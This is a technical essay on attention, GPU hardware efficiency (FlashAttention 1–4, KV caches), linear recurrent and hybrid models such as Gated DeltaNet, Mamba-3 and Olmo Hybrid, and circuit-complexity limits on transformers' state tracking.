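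Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, showed how to compute exactly the same result without storing the full table. Each GPU core has its own small memory, which holds 192 kilobytes on an A100. Together, these memories are about ten times as fast as the main one. The full table doesn't fit in a core's memory, but a tile does: a block of queries, a block of keys and values, and the scores between them.

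The softmax seems to rule this out, because every weight depends on the sum over the whole row. FlashAttention gets around the problem with running totals. For each query it keeps the highest score so far, $m$, the sum of exponentials so far, $\ell$, and an unfinished output, $o$. When a new tile supplies scores $s_j$ and values $v_j$, the update (in the simplified form that Dao gave it in the second version) is

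$$m' = \max(m, \max_j s_j)$$

$$\ell' = e^{m-m'}\,\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j - m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'}\,o + \sum_j e^{s_j - m'}\,v_j$$

After the last tile, the result is $o/\ell$. Subtracting the highest score keeps the exponentials from overflowing, and its effect cancels out in the final division. The factor $e^{m-m'}$ corrects the earlier totals whenever a higher score appears.

In the example with scores of 4, 1 and 0 and values of 10, 20 and 30, if the first tile contains the scores 1 and 0, then $m = 1$, $\ell = 1 + e^{-1} \approx 1.368$ and $o = 20 + 30e^{-1} \approx 31.04$. The second tile contains the score 4, which is a new maximum, so the old totals are multiplied by $e^{-3} \approx 0.0498$. This gives $\ell \approx 0.068 + 1 = 1.068$ and $o \approx 1.55 + 10 = 11.55$. The ratio $o/\ell$ is 10.81, the same as when the softmax is computed over all three scores at once.

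Standard implementations store the attention weights because gradient descent needs them again to compute the derivatives. FlashAttention discards them and recomputes them from the queries and keys, tile by tile, which adds arithmetic but reduces memory traffic. On GPT-2 medium with 1,024 tokens, Dao and colleagues measured about 13% more arithmetic than with standard attention, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and runtime from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

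Other researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it. Their methods reduced the arithmetic from quadratic in the length of the text to linear or nearly linear, but many ran no faster than standard attention, and few people adopted them. Dao and colleagues blame the focus on reducing the number of operations while ignoring memory access. In their tests, some approximate methods ran faster than FlashAttention, but only beyond about 1,000 tokens. This is good evidence for the hardware account, since an exact method beat approximate ones that did less arithmetic.

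### When the softmax became the slow part

The first FlashAttention reached only 25–40% of an A100's theoretical peak speed, while plain matrix multiplication can reach 80–90%. Dao's second version reached 50–73%. It spends less time outside the matrix units, for example by dividing by $\ell$ only once at the end. It also splits the text so that many cores can work on a single head. The first version gave each core a whole head for one text, which could leave cores idle on long texts because usually only a few fit in memory at once. For language models, the program can also skip the tiles that the causal mask would blank out entirely. These are about half of all tiles, and skipping them makes it 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast.

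On the next chip, the H100, the same program reached only 35%. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, raised this to as much as 75%, largely by letting the chip compute the softmax for one tile while its matrix units worked on another. This overlap needs extra space in the registers, the chip's fastest storage, which leaves less room for larger tiles. *Sim-FA* (2026) notes that the final compromise between overlap and tile size is chosen by timing the alternatives.

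The move to the B200 upset the balance again. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, compare the two chips' speeds per clock cycle. The B200's cores do twice as many matrix operations as the H100's but no more exponentials, and the softmax needs one exponential for every score. Take a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys with 128 numbers per key. The two matrix products need $4 \times 128^3$ operations and the softmax needs $128^2$ exponentials:

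| Per core | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix operations per cycle | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Exponentials per cycle | 16 | 16 |
| Cycles of matrix work per tile | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Cycles of exponentials per tile | 1,024 | 1,024 |

An H100 can compute the exponentials during the matrix work without adding to the total time. On a B200, the exponentials and the matrix work each take 1,024 cycles, so a program that alternated between the two would leave the matrix units idle half the time. With keys of 64 numbers, as in the 2017 model, the matrix work would fall to 512 cycles, while the exponentials would still take 1,024.

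FlashAttention-4 deals with this in three ways. It works on two blocks of queries in alternation, so that one is in the matrix units while the other is in the softmax. It also computes 10–25% of the exponentials on the core's general-purpose arithmetic units, using a polynomial. To do this it splits the exponent into a whole number and a fraction,

$$2^x = 2^{\lfloor x \rfloor} \cdot 2^{x - \lfloor x \rfloor}$$

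and then gets the first factor by shifting bits and approximates the second with a cubic. The approximation is about 600 times less accurate than the hardware's exponential, but the difference almost vanishes when the program rounds the result to 16 bits. Finally, it skips the correction by $e^{m-m'}$ unless the new maximum would change the totals by a factor of more than 256, and the final division still gives the right answer.

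With these changes, attention runs at up to 71% of the B200's peak. Calculating derivatives is limited instead by moving data in and out of the cores' small memories, which takes 3,328 cycles for the same tile size, compared with 2,560 for the matrix work. Zadouri and colleagues reduced the data movement to 2,688 cycles by having pairs of cores share data.

Much of attention's fit with GPUs is the result of engineering. The weight multiplications suited GPUs from the start, but attention itself needed four versions of expert software in four years, and on each new chip the previous version ran well below what the hardware could do. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, also points out that the gains depend on specific hardware. People put so much work into software only for a design they already consider worth having.

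### Long texts and one token at a time

FlashAttention reduces the memory that attention needs from quadratic to linear in the length of the text, but the arithmetic remains quadratic, so doubling the text still quadruples the work of comparing queries with keys. Dao and colleagues also prove that no exact attention method can move asymptotically less data than theirs for every size of fast memory.

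This dominates only in long sequences. In the standard design, a layer with vectors of length $d$ has about $12d^2$ weights, and each token uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes about $24d^2$ operations per token. With a causal mask, comparing a token with the earlier ones and averaging their values takes about $2nd$ operations on average in a sequence of $n$ tokens. The two amounts are equal at $n = 12d$, or about 49,000 tokens for vectors of 4,096 numbers. At a million tokens, the comparing and averaging would take about 20 times as much arithmetic as everything else in the layer.

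Generating text is a more serious weakness, because a transformer that writes one token at a time loses the parallelism that made training efficient. It can still process the prompt in parallel, because those tokens already exist. In their conclusion, Vaswani and colleagues said they wanted to make generation less sequential.

The keys and values of earlier tokens never change during generation, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting them. Software therefore stores them in the KV cache and computes only one new query, key and value per head for each new token. Each head must still compare the new query with every stored key. *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers* (2019) notes that each head's time and memory per token therefore grow in proportion to the length of the context.

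In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, each token adds a key and a value to the cache in every layer, about half a megabyte in total when stored as 16-bit numbers. After 100,000 tokens the cache occupies 52 gigabytes, and the GPU must read all of it to produce the next token. An A100 needs about 26 milliseconds to read the cache, compared with less than 0.2 milliseconds for the corresponding arithmetic, so the reading limits the model to fewer than 40 tokens per second.

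Serving many users at once solves this problem for the weights but not for the caches. All users share the same weights, so a GPU that handles 512 requests together reads each weight once and uses it 512 times. Each user's cache is different, and each number stored in it takes part in only one multiplication and one addition per generated token, which is one operation per byte however many users there are. Models can raise this ratio by letting several heads share the same keys and values. The caches also take up space, and an A100 with 80 gigabytes could hold this model's weights and one such cache, but not a second.

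A recurrent network avoids these problems with long contexts because its state has a fixed size. If efficient use of GPUs were all that mattered, companies that spend heavily on generation would have had good reason to return to recurrence. They kept attention for so long, which suggests they either valued its cheaper training or thought the lookup improved the text.

### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known general version of the hardware argument in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Researchers had the basic training method by the 1980s, but deep networks became practical only when people ran them on GPUs, which companies had developed for video games.

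For transformers, the argument is strongest as a point about how researchers compare designs. They test a new design on chips that multiply matrices very fast and do most other things slowly, and they compare it with attention software that specialists have tuned for years. An architecture that needed a tenth of the arithmetic could still lose every speed test if GPUs handled its operations badly. Its inventors would then struggle to train it at a large scale, so nobody would learn how good it might have been, and no company would build a chip for it. Most approximate attention methods failed to spread, which shows that this can happen even to designs closely related to standard attention.

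The main reply is that chip makers redesign chips around the work customers bring, so a valuable idea can lead to hardware that suits it. Zadouri and colleagues describe a general trend of speeding up the most important components, typically the matrix units. They also report that the B300, which followed the B200, computes exponentials twice as fast. That would cut the time for the exponentials to 512 cycles for the tile in the table. They don't give Nvidia's reasons, but attention is the obvious one. Nvidia has also changed its software. The team writes in a blog post, also titled *FlashAttention-4*, that newer versions of Nvidia's cuDNN library use many of FlashAttention-4's techniques and run about as fast.

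This reply explains the present better than the past. A B300 could not have helped a model in 2017, but chips that improve with each generation at the operations transformers use now make it harder for any rival to compete. An early advantage that came partly from luck would grow in the same way. The matrix units are also weaker evidence than the exponentials that chips were redesigned for transformers, because convolutional and recurrent networks use matrix multiplication too.

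The timing also counts against the lottery argument. The first transformers were trained on Nvidia's P100s, one generation before Volta introduced matrix units. The P100s weren't designed for attention, and convolutional translators could also use their fast parallel arithmetic, but the transformer still beat them. Hardware gives a good reason why classical recurrent networks fell behind, but it doesn't explain why attention did better than another design that trained in parallel. Recurrent layers with a linear update allow a closer comparison, because they can be trained in parallel but keep the fixed-size state.

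## Testing the two explanations on recurrent and hybrid models

If transformers displaced recurrent networks only because they train in parallel, a recurrent layer with a linear update, which can also be trained in parallel, should do as well as attention. If attention's ability to look up earlier tokens also matters, the recurrent layer should do worse because its state has a fixed size, mainly on tasks that need one specific item from earlier in the text.

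### Attention without the softmax

Softmax attention has to keep every earlier key, because its weights depend on the exponential of $q \cdot k$, and no finite table can store that for all future queries. Suppose a layer drops the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. Its output at position $t$ is then

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} v_j\,(k_j^T q_t) = \Big(\sum_{j \le t} v_j k_j^T\Big)\, q_t$$

The sum in brackets doesn't contain the query, so the layer can build it up as it reads:

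$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^T, \qquad o_t = S_t\, q_t$$

Each product $v_t k_t^T$ is a matrix with one row per number in the value and one column per number in the key. In this method, called linear attention, a single matrix $S$ of fixed size replaces the growing list of keys and values. The two formulas give the same output, although the first describes a kind of attention and the second a recurrent network.

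The drawback is that entries can interfere with each other. Suppose again that the values are single numbers, so $S$ is one row. Storing 10 under the key $(1, 0)$ and 20 under the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ gives the state $(22, 16)$. A query of $(1, 0)$ then returns 22 instead of 10, because the second key overlaps with the first by 0.6 and adds 12. Softmax attention can suppress a partial match like this by making the scores larger, but a linear layer can't.

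Keys at right angles to each other don't interfere, but there can be only as many of them as a key has dimensions.

### Overwriting an old entry

Plain addition also can't correct anything. If a computer program sets a variable to 10 and later to 30, and the layer uses the key $(1, 0)$ both times, the query returns 40. The delta rule fixes this by first checking what the state already returns for the key, and then adding only the difference. For keys of length 1,

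$$S_t = S_{t-1} + (v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^T = S_{t-1}(I - k_t k_t^T) + v_t k_t^T$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The query now returns 30. In the example with overlapping keys, the state returns 6 for $(0.6, 0.8)$ before the second update, so the layer adds 14 instead of 20 and the second lookup gives exactly 20. The first lookup is still wrong, at 18.4. The newest entry always comes out right, while older ones become distorted as similar keys arrive.

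Gated DeltaNet, one of the most widely used linear recurrent layers, combines the delta rule with gradual forgetting. Merrill, Li and colleagues, in *Olmo Hybrid*, use the form

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^T) + v_t k_t^T$$

The network computes $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. The factor $\alpha_t$ fades the whole state. At $\beta_t = ½$ the layer removes the old entry completely, and at lower values it leaves some of it. Above ½ it reverses the entry's sign, which helps with state tracking. Mamba-2, another common layer, fades its state but cannot erase a single entry.

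### Training a recurrence in parallel

A linear update can be parallelised because two steps merge into one. If every step has the form $S_t = S_{t-1}A_t + B_t$, then

$$S_t = S_{t-2}\,(A_{t-1}A_t) + (B_{t-1}A_t + B_t)$$

The combined update has the same form as a single step, with a new $A$ and a new $B$. A GPU can therefore merge steps 1 and 2 while it merges steps 3 and 4, then merge the results, and so on. It reaches the final state of a 1,024-token text in ten rounds, and a second pass fills in the states between. This method, called a parallel scan, doesn't work for a classical recurrent network, because two nonlinear updates in a row don't generally simplify to one update of the same kind.

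Many current layers use chunks instead, which make better use of the matrix units. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, describe the method for the Mamba family. The program cuts the text into chunks, compares all positions within a chunk at once, and passes only the state from one chunk to the next. For linear attention, the outputs of one chunk are

$$O = Q S_0^T + (L \odot QK^T)\,V$$

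Here $S_0$ is the state at the start of the chunk, $L$ is a causal mask with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With 8,192 tokens and chunks of 128, only 64 steps have to run in order. If the state and the heads also have 128 dimensions, treating the whole text as one chunk would take about 32 times as much arithmetic.

These layers train about as fast as attention. In a rough benchmark by Merrill and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter hybrid with Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers processed 8,200 tokens per second, compared with 8,000 for a transformer of similar size. Reaching that speed required removing two of the hybrid's 32 heads. With all 32, it had 7.7 billion parameters and processed 7,700 tokens per second.

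### What a fixed-size state loses

Early tests favoured the lookup explanation. In *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues argued that most of the difference in loss between transformers and linear recurrent models came from recall. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) found that recurrent models were similarly weak at copying, which induction heads make easy for a transformer.

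A fixed-size state limits how much a model can copy, because a state of $b$ bits can distinguish between at most $2^b$ texts. The state of one Gated DeltaNet layer in the 7-billion-parameter hybrid has about 553,000 numbers of 16 bits each, which would be enough to encode roughly 530,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary. The way the layer reads its state imposes a much tighter limit. A head with keys of 96 numbers can return at most 96 independent values exactly, so the layer's 30 heads can return at most 2,880 in total. An attention layer, by contrast, keeps a separate entry for every token.

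Newer recurrent layers no longer trail transformers in average loss, but they still do in recall. Lahoti and colleagues trained several 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss (lower is better), was 10.51 for the transformer, 10.45 for Gated DeltaNet, 10.47 for Mamba-2 and 10.35 for the basic version of Mamba-3. On seven standard language tests, Mamba-3 averaged 56.4% and the transformer 55.4%.

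They then tested whether the models could complete a statement with information from a document of up to 2,048 tokens. The hybrid in the table has five Mamba-3 layers for every attention layer.

| Test | Transformer | Mamba-3 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWDE | 48.9 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| FDA | 58.4 | 23.4 | 65.9 |
| SQuAD | 46.6 | 40.1 | 47.0 |
| TriviaQA | 67.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| Natural Questions | 31.7 | 26.5 | 33.4 |
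| DROP | 26.4 | 27.4 | 27.0 |

The pure recurrent model does worst on SWDE and FDA, which involve extracting details from semi-structured or unstructured documents. It does much better at finding one sentence planted in unrelated text, scoring 100% at 2,048 tokens on the easiest such test. This is probably because a planted sentence stands out, so the layer can learn to store it, whereas nothing in a document full of facts marks the one the question will need.

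At 4,096 tokens, twice the training length, Mamba-3 still scored 88.2% on that test, while the transformer scored zero. Lahoti and colleagues suspect the transformer failed because of its method of encoding positions, which often fails on texts longer than those in training. The result is weak evidence about the lookup, but it shows that attention doesn't guarantee recall.

The weakness in recall also appears in larger models. Falcon Mamba, which has 7 billion parameters and no attention, and the Olmo hybrid were each trained on about 6 trillion tokens. Merrill and colleagues compared Falcon Mamba with their hybrid on RULER, which tests retrieval and related skills in long texts. At 4,000 tokens, Falcon Mamba scored 68.2 and the hybrid scored 92.7. The lack of attention may not account for the whole difference, because the models had different training data and Falcon Mamba uses the first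 version of Mamba.

Parallel training therefore explains much of the competition over average loss, but it can't explain the results in the table, because all three models train in parallel and saw the same text.

### Hardware efficiency during generation

During generation, a recurrent layer reads a small state instead of a KV cache, which saves time but doesn't keep the GPU busy. Lahoti and colleagues calculate that a Mamba layer does about 2.5 operations per byte during generation, while an H100 needs about 295 to use its matrix units fully.

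One version of Mamba-3 raises arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved, by doing more arithmetic on each state while it is in the chip's fast memory. An ordinary Mamba layer updates the state with the product of two vectors. This version replaces the vectors with matrices four columns wide, so each token writes four entries to the state instead of one. With a state of 128 × 128 numbers per head, the paper's formulas give an intensity of about 7.8 operations per byte, up from about 2.4. The number of bytes moved hardly changes because the state is much larger than the new matrices.

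On an H100 with 16-bit numbers, the wider update increased the time for one generation step from 0.156 to 0.179 milliseconds. Perplexity improved from 10.35 to 10.24, even though other parts of the network had to shrink to keep the parameter count the same. Training takes up to twice as long. The gain in quality came from using arithmetic capacity that had been idle, which is the kind of effect the hardware explanation predicts.

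Mamba-3's speed advantage over attention grows with the length of the text. In another test by Lahoti and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter Llama transformer and basic Mamba-3 took about the same time to process a prompt and generate text at 512 tokens. At 16,384 tokens the transformer took seven times as long as Mamba-3, although it ran on vLLM, a standard software package optimised for text generation.

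### How much attention a hybrid needs

A hybrid model uses attention in some layers and recurrence in the rest. Results for the Mamba-3 hybrid suggest that a few attention layers can restore most of the recall lost in a purely recurrent model, and sometimes exceed a transformer's recall.

Across 72 models of 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters, with six kinds of linear layer, general language modelling performance stayed stable as the share of attention layers changed. Recall improved with more attention, especially with fewer than three linear layers per attention layer. With the better linear layers, linear-to-attention ratios between 3:1 and 6:1 were enough to match a transformer's recall. The linear layer that performed best on its own did not always perform best in a hybrid.

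Merrill and colleagues compared ratios at seven sizes. They measured the loss in bits per byte of text on a set of maths, coding and question-answering tasks, where lower is better. The largest models, nominally of 1 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Design | Share of attention layers | Parameters (millions, without embeddings) | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 1,279 | 0.682 |
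| One recurrent layer per attention layer | 50% | 1,414 | 0.674 |
| Three per attention layer | 25% | 1,482 | 0.669 |
| Seven per attention layer | 12.5% | 1,516 | 0.675 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 0% | 1,549 | 0.677 |

The differences are small, and the transformer has the fewest parameters. The hybrid with a 3:1 ratio has 16% more, which could account for part of its lead. Spreading the attention layers evenly through the network worked slightly better than putting most of them in the middle.

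Their results for Mamba-2 are harder to believe. A model with only Mamba-2 layers scored 2.39 bits per byte, far worse than any model in the table, whereas Mamba-2 had slightly lower perplexity than a transformer in the tests by Lahoti and colleagues. The implementation or training settings are a more likely cause than the layer itself. Small differences between recurrent layers in comparisons like these should therefore carry little weight.

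### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

The closest comparison at a larger scale is between two models from the Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid. Olmo 3 7B is a transformer in which only a quarter of the layers attend to the whole text. The rest use sliding-window attention, which limits each position to a certain number of recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid keeps the full attention layers and replaces the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet. Both models have about 7 billion parameters and were trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens.

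Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. It reached the same loss on web text from Common Crawl with 35% fewer. The two models process tokens at about the same speed, so the percentage savings in computation are similar to the savings in tokens.

After this first stage of training, the hybrid was ahead on mathematics (27.0 to 23.3) but behind on code (17.1 to 19.6) and on question answering in free text (66.8 to 68.5). After a second stage on selected data, it led in all five main categories, though by only 0.8 points in code.

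Results on RULER depend on text length and on how the models handle positions. YaRN rescales the position encoding to fit longer texts, while DroPE removes it.

| Length of text | Olmo 3, YaRN | Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | Olmo Hybrid, DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 8,000 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 32,000 | 78.9 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

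At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid leads Olmo 3 by 14.1 points when the hybrid uses DroPE, but by only 6.0 when both models use YaRN. Merrill and colleagues think DroPE suits hybrids because recurrent layers process tokens in order, which provides information about position. They report no result for Olmo 3 with DroPE, so it is unclear how much of the extra gain depends on recurrence.

Replacing short-window attention with a fixed-size matrix improves retrieval from long texts. Both models have the same share of full attention layers, so the comparison is between the matrix and the window. The window loses everything beyond its edge, while the matrix can keep some trace of much older text. At 4,000 tokens, where the window still covers most or all of the text, the transformer is ahead. This fits the lookup explanation, because direct access to the tokens works better when the layer has it.

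The recurrent layers also need much less memory. Merrill and colleagues give the following sizes for the state that one layer must keep during generation, in 16-bit numbers:

| Layer | Memory |
|---|---|
| Full attention, 32,768 tokens | 512 MiB |
| Full attention with shared keys and values, 32,768 tokens | 128 MiB |
| Sliding window of 4,096 tokens with shared keys and values | 16 MiB |
| Gated DeltaNet, any length | 1.05 MiB |

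The saving for the whole model is smaller, because the remaining attention layers still need caches that grow with the text. Olmo 3 7B doesn't share keys and values between heads, so a group of three window layers and one full layer would need about 704 MiB at this length (a MiB is slightly more than a million bytes). The corresponding group in the hybrid would need about 483 MiB.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Olmo Hybrid used a different learning rate schedule and an improved mix of training data prepared for a larger Olmo 3 model. Merrill and colleagues saw similar trends in early runs with the old data, but they didn't train a full-size hybrid on it.

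### What the scaling studies can support

To isolate the architecture, Merrill and colleagues also trained transformers, hybrids and pure Gated DeltaNet models at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. The data and optimiser settings were the same for all of them. They measured each model after five amounts of training and fitted a formula for the loss:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

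Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The constants $A$ and $B$ scale the loss that comes from having too few parameters or too little data.

With all five constants fitted freely, the uncertainties were too large to distinguish the hybrid from the transformer. Ai2's March 2026 announcement, *Introducing Olmo Hybrid*, also describes the differences between them as not statistically conclusive. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the data constant $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap.

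The exponent magnifies the 12% difference in $B$. With everything else equal, the hybrid would need only $(83.7/94.9)^{1/0.22} \approx 0.56$ times as many tokens, or 44% fewer. But the fit also gives the hybrid a slightly higher $E$, 1.58 compared with 1.55. For 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of about 2.15 for both designs, because the higher $E$, which is itself uncertain, cancels the hybrid's advantage in $B$ and its small advantage in $A$.

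Merrill and colleagues base their projected savings on the free fit. To reach a given loss, a transformer would need 1.32 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters, 1.68 times at 7 billion and 1.89 times at 70 billion. But the 95% interval at 7 billion runs from 0.91 to 3.47, so the hybrid may save nothing. Of the six sizes they project, only at 3 billion is the interval entirely above 1.

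In the paper's architecture diagram, the small transformers use the same sliding windows as Olmo 3, with full attention in only one layer in four. The experiments are therefore good evidence that Gated DeltaNet can replace windowed attention without harm, and probably with some benefit, but weaker evidence that a hybrid would beat a transformer with full attention in every layer.

### Why hybrids keep some attention

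Several companies have adopted hybrids despite these uncertainties. Merrill and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 among the models with Gated DeltaNet layers. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Three quarters of its layers use Moonshot's own variant of DeltaNet, and the rest use attention. Moonshot has kept recurrent layers in Kimi K3. Nvidia's Nemotron-H uses attention in only 8% of its layers and Mamba-2 in the others.

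MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, used linear attention in most layers of earlier models but returned to full attention for MiniMax-M2.

Merrill and colleagues' results show some of the risks a company takes in building a hybrid. After further training to follow instructions, Olmo Hybrid was better than Olmo 3 at general knowledge but worse at long mathematical reasoning. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the final version of Olmo Hybrid scored 10.2%, compared with 20.4% for Olmo 3. The training examples had been chosen for Olmo 3, so the hybrid might do better with examples chosen for it.

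Software problems can also make an early hybrid perform worse than its design allows. Small rounding errors can build up in a recurrent state because each update starts from the result of the last one. To get reliable answers, the team at first had to turn off an optimisation in the generation software, which cut the hybrid's speed at 32,000 tokens from 1,499 to 654 tokens per second on each GPU, compared with 1,247 for Olmo 3. Storing the recurrent state in 32-bit numbers also restored the scores, and later software changes recovered much of the lost speed.

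The hardware explanation is right that a successful design has to train in parallel. It is also right that good average loss doesn't require attention, since models without any now match transformers of similar size on that measure. The lookup explanation better accounts for why designers still keep some attention layers. Even Nemotron-H has a few, although their caches take up memory during generation.

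Timing also matters for the original dispute, because linear recurrent layers became competitive in language only after researchers let the current token control what the state keeps and forgets. Lahoti and colleagues credit the first Mamba, which appeared several years after the transformer, with narrowing the gap this way. In 2017, attention offered both parallel training and precise recall, and no recurrent design yet offered good substitutes for both.

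## What a fixed number of layers can compute in one pass

The parallelism that makes transformers quick to train also limits what they can compute before producing a token, because the number of layers stays the same however long the text is.

### Shallow circuits

Complexity theorists study such limits with circuits, networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. It measures how long the computation takes if every gate runs as soon as its inputs are ready.

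A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs whether at least (or at most) $k$ of them are 1. TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. It includes counting problems, such as determining whether a light has changed after someone flips its switch up to $n$ times. One level of gates can compare the number of flips with every possible total, and two more can determine whether the total is odd. A longer input needs more gates but no more depth.

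The class NC1 allows only gates that read one or two bits, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of levels. These circuits can solve every problem in TC0. Most complexity theorists believe they can solve more, but nobody has proved it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only TC0 problems in a single pass. They assume that for a text of $n$ tokens, each number in the network has on the order of $\log n$ bits, which is enough to store the position of any token but not enough for one vector to store the whole text. Attention adds up $n$ such numbers. Threshold gates can do this at a fixed depth, so a threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute a fixed number of layers. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the result to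 much higher precision than any practical model uses.

Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, an idea they call the parallelism tradeoff and describe as speculative. They add that the limits might help learning by narrowing the range of functions, though they have no evidence for this.

### The shell game

Five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them. Someone swaps two cups at a time, $n$ times, and the player has to say where the ball is. The order of the swaps matters here, whereas only the number of flips matters with the light switch. If the ball starts in position 1, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 moves it to position 3, but the same swaps in the opposite order move it to position 2.

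Shallow circuits can solve the game with three or four cups using a few rounds of counting, even though order matters there too. A theorem that David Barrington published in 1986 implies that the five-cup game is NC1-complete, which means that a simple translation turns any problem in NC1 into a shell game. So no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the five-cup game for every $n$ unless TC0 contains all of NC1.

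The shell game is an example of state tracking, which means keeping track of a situation as it changes. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses rearrangements like those in the shell game as a model for state tracking in general, because other tasks in the same family can be converted into them. Merrill and colleagues give the examples of working out a chess position from a list of moves, which in some notations is as hard as tracking the shells, and following a computer program that keeps reassigning variables.

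A classical recurrent network can play the game easily, by storing the arrangement in its state and updating it after each swap. Some linear recurrent layers can do this too, even though they train in parallel. In Gated DeltaNet, each token multiplies the state by $\alpha(I - 2\beta kk^T)$. With the key $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, no fading and $\beta = 1$, the matrix is

$$I - 2kk^T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

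which swaps two entries, so a state of $(10, 20)$ becomes $(20, 10)$. At $\beta = ½$ the result would be $(15, 15)$, and the layer would no longer know which number had been where. (The real layer keeps $\alpha$ and $\beta$ just below 1, so it can come very close to an exact swap.)

Mamba can shrink the entries of its state but can't swap them, and *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) places it within TC0, like the transformer. The paper also tests a modified linear layer whose whole update matrix depends on the current token. A single such layer learned to combine rearrangements and remained about as easy to parallelise.

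One layer can do this by using a parallel scan. The scan takes ten rounds for 1,024 tokens and twenty for a million, so the layer's computation gets deeper as the text gets longer. This weakens the parallelism tradeoff, because an architecture whose number of rounds grows logarithmically with the length of the text can track state and is only slightly slower than one with a fixed number of rounds.

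### Eight steps in three rounds

Transformers can gain the same ability from extra layers. Suppose a text lists, in scrambled order, who reports to whom in a company: A to B, B to C, and so on up to I. Finding the person eight levels above A seems to take eight lookups, each of which has to wait for the previous one. But an attention layer does lookups at every position at once. If each person's entry looks up the entry it currently points to and copies what it finds there, the distance doubles in every round:

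| | A's entry | C's entry | E's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | D | F |
| After round 1 | C | E | G |
| After round 2 | E | G | I |
| After round 3 | I | – | – |

Each round doubles the number of levels covered, so three rounds cover eight levels and ten would cover 1,024. The same method works for the shell game, where each round merges neighbouring rearrangements, as in the parallel scan.

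Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a version based on induction heads, in which the model must repeat an induction head's lookup $k$ times, each time starting from the token it has just found. They construct a transformer that does this with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers. That is two layers for $k = 1$, as in an ordinary induction head, and five for $k = 8$.

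Sanford and colleagues also show that the number of layers has to grow with $\log k$ unless the model becomes very large. This relies on the conjecture that a network of computers, each holding a small part of the data, needs on the order of $\log N$ rounds of messages to tell one ring of $N$ connected points from two rings of half the size. They prove that a transformer layer and a round of messages can simulate each other with modest overhead, so a minimum number of rounds implies a minimum number of layers. The transformers they trained showed the same dependence on depth and learned something similar to the doubling procedure. Recurrent models, including Mamba, can't solve the task efficiently.

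In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough to track state over $n$ symbols, provided the number of possible states is fixed. By this formula, 32 layers can handle 64 swaps and 80 layers can handle 262,144. The paper's introduction gives higher figures, 107 and 440,000, than the formula supports. They also show that about $2\log_2 n$ layers, plus a fixed number, can determine whether two points in a network of $n$ points are connected. That construction is less practical because it needs $n^3$ blank tokens to work in, or about two million for 128 points.

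They then trained transformers on a harder relative of the shell game, in which each token is one of 60 rearrangements of five objects and the model has to give the combined result so far. For each model they recorded the longest sequence on which it was still at least 95% accurate. With vectors of 512 numbers and between 6 and 24 layers, the best models roughly followed

$$\text{layers} = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

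Every 4.8 extra layers therefore doubled the length. The fit gives about 23 tokens for 6 layers and about 310 for 24. Wider vectors helped much less. In 6-layer models, going from 128 to 1,024 numbers per vector raised the fitted length only from about 9 tokens to about 30. The slope of 4.8 is close to the 4 in the theoretical construction, which is good evidence that training can find such a solution when it has enough examples (here 100 million sequences).

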